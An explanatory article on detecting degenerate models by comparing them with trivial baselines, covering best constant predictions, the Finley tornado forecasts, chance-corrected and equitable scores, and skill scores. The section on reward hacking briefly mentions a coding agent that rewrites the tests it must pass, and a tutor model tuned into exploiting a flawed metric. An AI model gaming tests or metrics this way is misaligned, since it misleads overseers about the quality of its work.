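# Comparing trained models with trivial baselines to detect degenerate solutions

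## What a degenerate solution is

In machine learning, a degenerate solution scores well on an objective or metric without doing what the task's designers wanted. A rain forecasting model for a desert can predict "dry" every day and be right on nearly all of them. A sales model can predict the average of past sales for every product. Both may score respectably without having learned anything about weather or customers. The usual check is to run a rule that needs no learning on the same cases and see whether the trained model does better.

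Most of the vocabulary comes from supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a target from inputs, using examples that contain both. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower a loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the target. The mean loss is the average over a dataset, and a loss curve plots it against training time. A metric is the number people use to judge the model. It may be the loss, but it is often something easier to interpret, such as accuracy, the share of correct answers. Held-out data are examples that evaluators keep out of training so that the score on them reflects performance on new examples.

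A baseline is a simpler predictor that evaluators score on the same data as the model for comparison. A trivial baseline involves little or no learning. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, define a "trivial predictor" as one that returns the same value for every input, such as the mean of the training targets, or applies a fixed rule with no fitted parameters. In forecasting, a similar baseline repeats the last observation (persistence).

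A raw score means little without a trivial baseline for comparison. In Inria's tutorial *Comparing model performance with a simple baseline*, a decision tree's house price predictions are off by more than $45,000 on average, but always predicting the mean price gives about twice that error. Conversely, Skeptric's *Constant Models* (2019) points out that 85% accuracy is a small improvement if 83% of cases fall in one class, since always predicting that class is 83% accurate. Ellington and colleagues had a language model write simple baselines for 36 prediction tasks from Nature, Science and Cell-family journals, and on 12 of them the median baseline matched or beat the published deep-learning score. Those baselines were fitted models, much stronger than a constant prediction, so the result is evidence of weak comparisons rather than of degenerate models.

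### The best constant answer

A model that ignores its inputs can do no better than the best constant prediction, which depends on the loss. The textbook chapter *Supervised Learning Foundations* gives the example of five holidays lasting 1, 6, 6, 2 and 1 days. A constant prediction of 3.2 days minimises the squared error and 2 days minimises the absolute error, while 1 and 6 days tie for the most exact matches.

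For squared error, write ȳ for the mean of the n targets yᵢ and c for the constant. Expanding the square around the mean gives

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − c)² = (ȳ − c)² + (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

The cross term drops out because deviations from the mean sum to zero. Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is zero at c = ȳ. So the mean is the best constant, and the remaining loss is the variance of the targets. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on learning representations of trajectories, uses this identity to show that a model with constant output cannot have a reconstruction error below the variance.

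For absolute error, suppose that of n targets, m lie below the constant prediction c and k lie above it. Raising c by a small step ε moves it further from the m targets below and closer to the k targets above, so the mean loss changes by ε(m − k)/n. The loss falls while more targets lie above c than below, and it stops falling at the median. So if more than half the targets are zero, the best constant is zero.

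For yes-or-no events, code the outcome as 1 or 0 and let b be the base rate, the share of cases in which the event occurs. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so the squared-error result applies, and the best constant forecast is b, which scores b(1 − b). For a forecast probability p, log loss is −ln p when the event happens and −ln(1 − p) when it does not, so a constant p has an average loss of −b ln p − (1 − b) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative, −b/p + (1 − b)/(1 − p), to zero gives p = b again. For accuracy, the best constant prediction is the majority class, because predicting the same class every time is right as often as that class occurs.

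| Objective | Best constant | Value it reaches | With 10% positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean | variance | 0.09 |
| Absolute error | median | mean distance from the median | 0.10 |
| Brier score | base rate b | b(1 − b) | 0.09 |
| Log loss | base rate b | −b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b) | 0.325 nats |
| Accuracy | majority class | share of that class | 90% |

The last column can be calculated from a dataset of, say, 1,000 cases with 100 positives. Always answering "no" is right 900 times, which is 90% accuracy. Always predicting a probability of 0.1 gives a squared error of (0.9)² = 0.81 on each positive and (0.1)² = 0.01 on each negative, so the Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The log loss is 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105, or about 0.325 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Both losses look good compared with the 0.25 and 0.693 from always predicting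 0.5. *Supervised Learning Foundations* gives 0.25 and 0.693 as losses that any method should beat, but recommends the best constant on the training set as the real baseline and warns that this constant is often difficult to beat by much.

Lecture slides from LMU Munich compare each best constant prediction with the best prediction that can use the inputs. The formulas differ only in that the second conditions on the inputs, so the overall mean becomes the mean among cases with the same inputs, and the median and base rate change in the same way. A perfect model therefore improves on the constant only to the extent that these quantities vary with the inputs.

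A loss curve that flattens near the loss of the best constant prediction is evidence that the model does no better than a constant. Several causes can produce this plateau, and they need different fixes.

### The trivial answer is the true optimum

Demand for spare parts is zero in most periods, with an occasional order. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated such series, with an order in 30% of periods, and ran TimesFM-3 on them, a Google forecasting network with about 330 million parameters. Since the median of these series is at or near zero, the derivation above implies that always forecasting zero should do well on absolute error. That forecast had the lowest scaled absolute error at every series length, 0.668 to 0.718 against 0.683 to 0.780 for TimesFM-3, but a warehouse that stocked by it would hold nothing. On scaled root mean squared error, always forecasting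 zero scored 0.785 to 0.825, worse than the plain mean of the history, which scored 0.692 to 0.744.

TimesFM-3 uses its median as its point forecast, so its forecasts also stayed close to zero and implied persistent stock-outs. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory instead averaged its nine predicted deciles, without retraining the model, its squared-error score improved from 0.774–0.806 to 0.694–0.760 and most of the bias disappeared. The deciles already contained the information needed for a better forecast, but the metric favoured the median, which was a useless summary of them.

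The same thing happens with real data. In *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), a study of demand forecasting, always predicting zero gives the lowest absolute error on three of five datasets. The study labels this baseline degenerate, excludes it from the ranking and treats point accuracy as a secondary diagnostic. Excluding the baseline does not fix the metric, because other methods can still score better by moving their forecasts towards zero.

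Training objectives can have the same defect. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves this for an encoder that must predict its own next internal vector. The encoder can reach the lowest possible loss by mapping every image to one fixed vector (representation collapse), so a small training loss is not evidence of learning. The remedy in all these cases is a different objective or metric, because more data or longer training would, if anything, bring the model closer to the trivial answer.

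### Training misses a better solution

Here the objective is sound and the model could meet it, but the optimiser has settled on a poor solution or has not yet reached a good one. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer (the network type behind language models) to read 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum, modulo 17, of each neighbouring pair. The network is large enough to do this perfectly, but for a long stretch its loss hardly moved. It copied the first number correctly and then mostly repeated itself. The share of outputs that matched the next output rose to about 0.8 within about 50 training steps. Later, the loss dropped suddenly and the network solved the task.

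During the plateau, the network's attention, the weights that determine which inputs feed each output, was already shifting towards the right pairs. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on those pairs by ten from the start, training converged sooner. When they scaled it down, the repetitive phase lasted much longer. They found the same repetition early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models.

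More training does not always get a model out of a degenerate solution. *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025) describes fitting a small network to a sine wave with exact Newton steps, which look for points where the loss is flat in every direction. In one experiment, nine of ten runs ended at a trivial solution in which the network's components were unrelated to the target and their coefficients were zero. The output was therefore zero everywhere, which is also the mean of the wave. The curvature at that point showed a saddle, so lower loss was available nearby.

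The remedy in such cases is to change the training by using more steps, another optimiser or initialisation, or sometimes another architecture. Changing the metric would be a mistake, because it correctly measures the failure.

### The data hold nothing to learn

If the inputs carry no information about the target, the target's conditional mean equals its overall mean, so the best possible model predicts that constant. The tutorial *Baselines and the Good-Enough Bar* advises that a model which barely beats the constant usually calls for investigation rather than more tuning. It lists features without signal, noisy or inconsistent labels, and a badly posed prediction task as likely causes. The corresponding fixes are new inputs, cleaner labels, or a different prediction task.

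The simulated spare-parts demand is another such case. Each period is independent of the last, so past orders can be used to estimate the overall distribution but not to predict timing. Changing the metric removed the reward for forecasting zero, but there was still no further pattern for TimesFM-3 to find. On a score for the whole predicted distribution, where lower is better, the deciles of each series' own history scored 0.282 to 0.314, slightly better than TimesFM-3's 0.288 to 0.325.

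If a model only matches a constant prediction, a second predictor is needed to tell whether the dataset has no usable signal or the training failed. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 small networks to predict the fitness of protein variants and tested them on variants unlike those in training. On data for the enzyme amylase, 24% of the networks collapsed to a constant output. A selection rule that favours low internal activity repeatedly chose nearly inactive networks. In all 20 repetitions, its choice beat the network with the best validation loss (loss on held-out cases that resemble the training data), with a median squared error of 1.145 against 2.54. But predicting the training mean for every variant also scores 1.145, and the best network in the pool reached only 1.13. On a second protein dataset,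 the training mean scored 29.8 and the network chosen by validation loss scored 22.9, so a constant output there would clearly have been a failure.

The amylase result shows only that a constant was close to the best these networks could do in squared error, not that the data contain nothing to learn. As Nagarsekar and colleagues point out, the benchmark's makers found that protein language models do substantially better on the same variants without any training on these measurements.

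### The metric favours trivial answers over a working model

On the same 1,000 cases, a detector might catch 60 of the 100 positives and raise 80 false alarms. It would be right on 60 + 820 = 880 cases, an accuracy of 88%, which is two percentage points below always answering "no". The detector would still be useful for many purposes, but retraining it to raise accuracy would push it towards answering "no" every time.

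*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) shows a model being trained into a degenerate solution. The paper's metric scores an AI tutor's plan of five learning activities by checking each choice separately against a fixed description of the learner and averaging the results, so the highest-scoring plan repeats the best single option five times. Qwen3-32B, an open model, varied its choices before any tuning, but after fine-tuning on metric-maximising plans it repeated itself in every case, including for 200 learners who were not in the fine-tuning data. On the 30 cases with the lowest initial scores, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while trained educators' ratings fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5.

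The drop in ratings may partly reflect factors other than repetition. The educators' "before" plans came from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, though untuned Qwen scored about the same on the metric. The tuned model's explanations had also become short and generic. Still, the lowest ratings came from responses that mentioned monotony. On one type of choice, the tuned model assigned all 200 new learners the same option, but the metric's average rose because gains on other types of choice outweighed the loss.

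Here the metric needs repair before anyone uses it to select or train models, but the model can stay as it is. Scoring a few constant answers first would have exposed both problems with little effort. A patch to the metric may not be enough. When Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz built the learner's progress into the score, the metric still scored the repetitive plans higher, though by a smaller margin.

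### Overfitting, shortcuts, reward hacking and model collapse

A model overfits when it fits peculiarities of the training cases that do not recur, so its training loss is low and its held-out loss is higher. A constant predictor normally shows no such gap. Gopalani and Hu drew fresh examples at every step, so training and test loss were nearly equal throughout the plateau. Held-out data alone, though the standard defence against overfitting, will therefore not expose a degenerate solution. Constants can still overfit in a small way. *Supervised Learning Foundations* notes that if a category never occurs in training, a constant that predicts the observed frequencies gives it zero probability, and one test case of that category makes the log loss infinite.

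Shortcut learning is closer to a degenerate solution. The model uses its input but relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer, as when a chest X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. Such a model can beat every constant prediction by a wide margin. Detecting the shortcut requires either an input-blind baseline, which doesn't use the part of the input the task is supposed to require, or new data in which the correlation no longer holds.

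Reward hacking occurs when optimisation exploits a flaw in the score. The term describes how a behaviour came about, and the behaviour can be elaborate. For example, a coding agent that rewrites the tests it has to pass is reward hacking, but its behaviour is far from constant. The tuned tutor is arguably both a reward hack and a degenerate solution. A network stuck on a plateau is a degenerate solution but not a reward hack, because it has not exploited a flaw in the score.

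Model collapse concerns where the training data come from. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) describe it as a progressive loss of performance when generative models train on the output of earlier models. They note that definitions vary, and their own compares a model's error with the error it would have after training on the same amount of natural data. Their baseline is therefore another trained model, whereas the test for a degenerate solution uses a rule that has learned almost nothing.

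## Scores for yes-or-no predictions that give no credit for guessing

A constant answer can score higher on accuracy than a working model, and forecasters have known this since 1884. That spring, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made experimental tornado forecasts, usually twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996) pools the results into one table in *The Finley Affair*.

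| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which for the whole table is (28 + 2,680)/2,803 = 96.6%. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert of the Geological Survey pointed out that anyone who predicted "no tornado" every time would have scored 2,752/2,803 = 98.2%, making 51 errors compared with Finley's 95.

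Finley's forecasts were still informative, since a tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. Yet he could have raised his accuracy by discarding some of this information. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that if Finley had randomly changed about half of his "tornado" forecasts to "no tornado", his hits would have fallen to 14 and his false alarms to 37, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4%.

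### The replies to Finley

Gilbert first tried leaving out the correct negatives. He divided the hits by all cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. But he rejected this ratio because it depends on how common the event is. The same calculation for the "no tornado" forecasts gives 2,680/2,775 = 0.966.

He then subtracted the hits that come from luck. Suppose a guesser spreads 100 "tornado" forecasts at random over the 2,803 cases. Tornadoes occur in 51 of the 2,803, so the guesser can expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.82 hits. Taking these out of both the numerator and the denominator gives what Gilbert called the ratio of success:

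(28 − 1.82)/(123 − 1.82) = 0.216.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied in November 1884 with a different idea. He imagined that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the forecasts and a random guesser makes the rest. Say the guesser predicts "tornado" with probability q. The hit rate, meaning the share of tornadoes that the pair forecast, is then i + (1 − i)q. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of tornado-free cases in which they forecast one, is (1 − i)q, since only the guesser raises false alarms. Subtracting one rate from the other leaves i:

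i = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523.

So Finley's table is what we would expect from someone who knows the answer 52% of the time and says "tornado" at random in about 5.5% of the remaining cases.

M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, wanted to count both the share of tornado forecasts that came true (28/100) and the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28/51), so he corrected each fraction for chance and multiplied the results. The product equals Peirce's index times the same index with forecasts and outcomes swapped, which is the tornado rate after forecasts of a tornado minus the rate after forecasts of no tornado. For Finley's forecasts, this gives 0.523 × (0.280 − 0.009) = 0.142.

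In 1888 Doolittle also applied Gilbert's correction to accuracy itself. The guesser with 100 "tornado" forecasts expects 1.82 hits and 2,703 × 2,752/2,803 = 2,653.82 correct negatives, or 2,655.64 correct forecasts in total. Finley had 2,708, so the corrected score is

(2,708 − 2,655.64)/(2,803 − 2,655.64) = 0.355.

Meteorologists call this the Heidke skill score, after a 1926 paper. It is also Cohen's kappa, which *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) gives as observed accuracy minus expected accuracy, divided by one minus expected accuracy. Doolittle had a low opinion of the score because he thought averages over two such different kinds of forecast were already worthless, and that removing chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

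Later researchers reinvented most of these scores, usually without knowing of the originals. In *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, Beh (2024) counts the exchange among the first serious attempts to measure association in a table of categories.

| Score | Later names | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Always "tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's uncorrected ratio | threat score, critical success index, Jaccard | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
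| Gilbert's ratio of success | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce's index | true skill statistic, Youden's J | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |
| Doolittle's index (1885) | square of the Matthews correlation | 0.142 | undefined | undefined |
| Doolittle's corrected accuracy (1888) | Heidke skill score, Cohen's kappa | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who always says "no tornado" has no hits and expects none by luck, so the numerator of Gilbert's ratio of success is zero. It is also zero for someone who always says "tornado", who gets 51 hits and expects 2,803 × 51/2,803 = 51 by luck. Peirce's index is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and it is zero for a constant forecast because the two rates are either both 0 or both 1. Doolittle's index of 1885 comes out as 0/0 for constant forecasts, so software needs a convention for that case, and the natural choice is zero.

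### Why the corrected scores disagree about Finley

All four corrected scores have essentially the same numerator: hits × correct negatives − false alarms × misses, which Doolittle's 1885 index squares. For Finley this is 28 × 2,680 − 72 × 23 = 73,384. The numerator is zero when forecasts and outcomes are unrelated, so all four scores are zero for forecasts with no skill. Their denominators differ, which changes how much each kind of error lowers the score.

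Part of the disagreement is only a difference in scale. If K is the Heidke score, Gilbert's ratio of success equals K/(2 − K), so a Heidke score of 0.355 is equivalent to a Gilbert ratio of 0.216, and the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order.

Peirce's index and Gilbert's ratio of success can rank forecasts differently. Peirce's index divides false alarms by the 2,752 tornado-free cases, so each false alarm lowers the index very little. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, with the same hits and misses, Peirce's index would have fallen only from 0.523 to 0.497, while Gilbert's ratio would have fallen from 0.216 to 0.130. Peirce's index may be more relevant to someone who mainly fears an unannounced tornado, but someone who has to act on every warning will care more that 72% of Finley's actual warnings were false.

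A forecaster can also have a positive Heidke score and still be less accurate than the best constant answer. The guesser in the Heidke formula predicts "tornado" as often as Finley did and is right 94.7% of the time, which is less often than a forecaster who always predicts "no tornado". With that constant forecast as the baseline, the same formula gives (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86. The Heidke score measures whether Finley's warnings went to the right cases, while the score of −0.86 measures whether he should have issued any warnings if all errors are equally bad.

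### Equitability

In 1992 the meteorologists Gandin and Murphy formalized the idea behind these corrections as a requirement they called equitability. An equitable score has to give every random forecaster the same expected score, including forecasters who always give the same answer (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010, *Equitability Revisited*). Gandin and Murphy also required the score to be a weighted sum of the four cells of the table, with weights that depend only on the base rate.

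Only Peirce's index meets both conditions, apart from versions with a different scale or zero point. For a given base rate, any such weighted sum reduces to A × (hit rate) + B × (false alarm rate) + C. A guesser who says "yes" with probability q has an expected hit rate and false alarm rate of q, so the expected score is (A + B)q + C. This is the same for every q only if B = −A, which makes the score A × (hit rate − false alarm rate) + C.

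Hogan and colleagues would drop the weighted-sum condition, since it has little to do with fairness between guessers. The Heidke score would then count as equitable, but Gilbert's ratio of success, now called the "equitable threat score", still would not. For example, suppose two of four cases are positive and a guesser labels two at random as positive. The guesser gets both right with probability 1/6 and scores 1, gets one right with probability 4/6 and scores 0, and gets none right with probability 1/6 and scores −1/3. The average is 1/9 instead of zero. On Peirce's index the three scores are 1, 0 and −1, which average to zero. In practice the flaw hardly matters, because the guesser's expected score on Gilbert's ratio falls below 0.01 beyond about 30 cases.

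In machine learning, *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) defines a very similar property called the constant baseline. The definition covers random labels in any proportion but excludes strictly constant answers, for which some metrics are undefined. To apply Gandin and Murphy's requirement to common metrics, we consider a guesser who labels a random share q of the cases as positive, with π as the base rate. Van de Bijl and colleagues derive the expected scores for the first four metrics below.

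| Metric | Guesser's expected score | Equitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π) | no, unless π = 1/2 |
| F1 | 2qπ/(q + π) | no, it rises with q |
| Balanced accuracy | 1/2 | yes |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | yes, if constants count as 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 1/2 | yes |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of negatives that the model labels correctly. It equals (1 + Peirce's index)/2, which is 0.761 for Finley, so it has all of the index's properties. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between predicted and true labels, coded as 0 and 1.

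Computing the area under the ROC curve requires a numerical score for each case instead of a yes or no. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold for predicting "yes" changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives every case the same score, every comparison is a tie and the area is 1/2. If the scores are random, the positive case is as likely to have the higher score as the lower one, so the expected area is also 1/2.

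A metric that gives credit for guessing can rank a guesser above a model with skill. Suppose half the cases are positive, and a detector catches 50% of them while flagging 10% of the negatives. Its F1 score is 0.625, lower than the 0.667 obtained by labelling every case positive.

### F1 and the model that always answers "positive"

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the hit rate). If a model labels every case as positive, it catches every positive, so recall is 1. Its precision is the share of all cases that are positive, which is π. The harmonic mean of the two is

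F1 = 2 × π × 1/(π + 1) = 2π/(1 + π).

| Base rate π | F1 for always "positive" |
|---|---|
| 1.8% (Finley's tornadoes) | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0.182 |
| 25% | 0.400 |
| 50% | 0.667 |
| 75% | 0.857 |
| 90% | 0.947 |

F1 guards reasonably well against constant answers when the event is rare. Finley's tornado forecasts score 0.371, while always answering "tornado" scores 0.036 and always answering "no tornado" scores zero because it has no hits. F1 offers almost no protection when the event is common. This matters for safety benchmarks such as R-Judge, where labelling everything "unsafe" is an obvious strategy.

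The result also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. If "no tornado" is the positive class, Finley's F1 is 0.983 and the constant forecast "no tornado" scores higher, at 0.991. F1 is a rescaling of the uncorrected ratio that Gilbert rejected. If v is that ratio, F1 = 2v/(1 + v).

Subtracting the guesser's expected score corrects F1 the same way it corrects accuracy. Finley's F1 is 56/151, and the guesser's expected F1 with 100 "tornado" forecasts is 3.64/151. The corrected score is (56 − 3.64)/(151 − 3.64) = 0.355, which is the Heidke score again. The corrected versions of accuracy and F1 are always algebraically identical, so a paper that reports kappa has already reported a chance-corrected F1.

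An evaluator who prefers an uncorrected metric can report the best score a guesser can expect without looking at the inputs. Van de Bijl and colleagues calculate this by choosing the q that maximizes the guesser's expected score. For accuracy, that means always predicting the majority class, and for F1, always answering "positive". *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that no rule that ignores the inputs does better on average, provided the metric does not depend on the order of the cases.

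On a dataset of 303 patients, 139 of them with heart disease, always predicting disease has an F1 of 0.629. Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard classifiers with default settings on 90% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Two of the classifiers, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, had a lower F1 than the baseline. The test set held only about 30 patients, so the result is weak evidence about the two methods in general, but it shows that a model can fall below the baseline without any obvious sign of failure.

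### Weaknesses of the corrected scores

The main weakness of Peirce's index is its handling of rare events, where people most want to use it. In Finley's table, one more hit adds 1/51 to the index, and one more false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so a single hit offsets almost 54 false alarms. The Australian research centre CAWCR notes in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* that the index tends towards the plain hit rate when events are rare.

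A forecaster maximises Peirce's index by forecasting a tornado whenever its probability is above the base rate of 1.8%. If the probability is r, forecasting a tornado adds r/51 to the expected hit rate and (1 − r)/2,752 to the expected false alarm rate. The increase in the hit rate is larger whenever r is above 51/2,803, which is the base rate. For accuracy, the threshold would be 50%. Neither threshold seems a sensible default for tornado warnings, where the right one depends on how much harm misses and false alarms cause.

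Kappa and the Matthews correlation count false alarms more heavily, but they change with the base rate even when the detector stays the same. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calculates the scores for 9,261 combinations of base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate, and finds that kappa and the Matthews correlation are lower at very low and very high base rates, while Peirce's index does not change.

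If a detector catches 80% of positives and flags 10% of negatives, its Peirce's index, kappa and Matthews correlation are all about 0.70 when half the cases are positive. When only 1% are positive, Peirce's index is still 0.70, but kappa falls to 0.12 and the Matthews correlation to 0.23. These low values reflect a real problem, since more than 92% of the detector's alarms are false at that base rate. But because kappa varies with the base rate, we can learn little about which of two detectors is better from a kappa of 0.3 on one dataset and 0.5 on another.

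Very rare events cause a further problem. In real forecasting systems the hit rate usually falls as the event becomes more extreme, and Peirce's index and the Heidke score then shrink towards zero. Hogan and colleagues call such scores degenerate, meaning they no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones (a different sense from a degenerate solution). Scores that use logarithms avoid this but need a lot of data. One of them, the symmetric extreme dependency score, compares the logarithm of the hits expected by chance with the logarithm of the actual hits. With 1,000 cases and a base rate of 2%, a random forecaster who predicts the event as often as it occurs has an expected score of about −0.5 instead of zero. It takes more than 25,000 cases to bring this within 0.01 of zero. Hogan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the random forecaster's expected score for the actual sample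 size and rescaling so that a perfect score is still 1. This raises Finley's score from 0.593 to 0.646.

Equitable scores can still disagree about which model is better, so choosing one also requires deciding how many false alarms a hit is worth. Gösgens and colleagues compared metrics on a rain forecasting model at Yandex, treating six probability thresholds as six versions of the model. Accuracy and balanced accuracy disagreed about which of two versions was better in 96.5% of comparisons. This is expected, because accuracy favours high thresholds for rain and balanced accuracy favours low ones. But balanced accuracy also disagreed with the Matthews correlation in 52% of comparisons, although both have a constant baseline. Kappa and the Matthews correlation disagreed in only 6.7%.

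All of these scores also take the four counts as given. The number of correct negatives can be arbitrary. Finley would have had many more of them if he had divided the same territory into smaller districts. In 1887, H. A. Hazen's *Verification of Tornado Predictions* raised a related objection. Under Gilbert's method, a tornado just outside the district for which Finley forecast it counts twice against him, as a false alarm and as a miss. The forecasts of June 1885 had 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, which gives 15% on Gilbert's uncorrected ratio. Hazen gave partial credit for near misses and arrived at 49%. The objection is reasonable, but he did not work out what a guesser would score under the more generous rules, so it is unclear how much of the increase reflects skill.

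## Skill scores for numbers and probabilities

When Doolittle corrected Finley's accuracy for chance, he divided Finley's gain over a guesser by the gain a perfect forecaster would have made. The same calculation works with other scores and other baselines, and its general form is the skill score:

skill = (model's score − baseline's score)/(perfect score − baseline's score).

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model that only matches the baseline has 0, and a worse model has a negative skill with no lower limit. Most scores for numbers and probabilities are errors, for which a perfect score is zero, so the formula shortens to

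skill = 1 − (model's error)/(baseline's error).

In the amylase experiment, the network with the best validation loss typically had a skill of 1 − 2.54/1.145 = −1.22 against the training mean. The best network in the pool had a skill of 0.01. On the second protein dataset, the network chosen by validation loss had a skill of 0.23.

### R², Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency and the Brier skill score

Several well-known statistics are this formula with a particular baseline. R² is one minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the targets from their mean. Dividing both sums by the number of cases gives the mean squared errors of the model and of a baseline that always predicts the mean. Hydrologists call this the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency when the targets are river flows.

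The Brier skill score applies the formula to probability forecasts, usually with the base rate b as the baseline. The Brier score is a mean squared error, so the Brier skill score is also an R² if b is the base rate of the test cases.

| Score | Error | Usual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-squared-error skill score | squared error | any reference forecast |
| R² | squared error | mean of the test targets |
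| Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency | squared error | mean observed flow |
| Brier skill score | Brier score | base rate |
| 1 − U² (Theil's U) | squared error | last observation |

On held-out data, a constant prediction c has an R² of −(ȳ − c)²/s², where ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the test targets. This follows from the identity for squared error in the first section. A model that has collapsed to the training mean therefore has an R² of zero or slightly below. If the training and test means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, R² is −0.01.

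Some papers use "R²" for the squared correlation between predictions and targets, which is not a skill score because it ignores bias. If the targets are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 11, 12 and 13, the squared correlation is 1. The mean squared error is 100 and the variance of the targets is 0.67, so the skill is −149.

The choice of baseline can greatly change a skill score. If a river's seasonal cycle accounts for 80% of the variance in its flow, predicting the usual flow for the time of year has a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.80, and a model with 0.85 is only slightly better. If S is the model's skill and S′ is the new baseline's skill, both measured against the old baseline, then the model's skill against the new baseline is (S − S′)/(1 − S′), which here is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

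### Theil's U and MASE

Economic forecasters often compare a model with persistence. Theil's U, in the version that does this, is the model's root mean squared error divided by that of persistence, so a value below 1 means that the model does better. A U of 0.9 corresponds to a squared-error skill of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. (Theil used the same letter for another statistic that has no such baseline.)

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, divides the model's mean absolute error by the mean absolute change in the historical data:

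MASE = mean of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the test period / mean of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history.

Here ŷₜ is the forecast and m is the season length, for example 12 for monthly data, or 1 if there is no season. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses MASE to score point forecasts on 100 forecasting tasks, partly because it makes series with different units comparable.

A MASE above 1 does not show that a model did worse than persistence on the test period, because the denominator comes from the history. Suppose a shop sold 10, 12, 11 and 13 units in four weeks, so the average absolute change was 5/3, and then sold 14 and 17 in the next two. A model that predicted 13 and 14 has a mean absolute error of 2 and a MASE of 1.2. Persistence, which predicts 13 both times, has a mean absolute error of 2.5 and a MASE of 1.5. The model's skill against persistence is therefore 1 − 1.2/1.5 = 0.2.

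### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, the ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms that separate the two abilities.

Sort N forecasts into groups by their stated probability. Group k has nₖ forecasts of pₖ, and the event occurs in a share oₖ of them. By the same identity for squared error, the group's Brier score is (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The second term is the variance of outcomes within the group. Averaged over all groups, it equals the total variance b(1 − b) minus the variance between groups. This gives

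Brier = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures calibration error, the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups' outcome rates differ from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If the baseline is the base rate of the test cases, skill equals (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty.

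A forecaster who always states the base rate puts every case in one group, with pₖ = oₖ = b. Reliability is zero because the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and resolution is zero because they don't distinguish between cases. The Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty.

In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 cases are positive. A model selects 100 cases, 55 of which are positive. It gives each of the other 900, 45 of which are positive, a probability of 5%. The table compares a version of the model that gives the selected cases a probability of 50% with an overconfident version that gives them 90%.

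| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.250 | −1.78 |
| Model, 50% or 5% | 0.0003 | 0.0225 | 0.068 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident model, 90% or 5% | 0.0123 | 0.0225 | 0.080 | 0.11 |

If forecasters are ranked only by calibration, "always 10%" comes first, ahead of two more useful models. An evaluator who reports only calibration error therefore cannot detect a degenerate forecaster. Resolution detects one, but it is not a sufficient measure of quality either, because a model that swapped its two probabilities would have the same resolution and a very poor Brier score.

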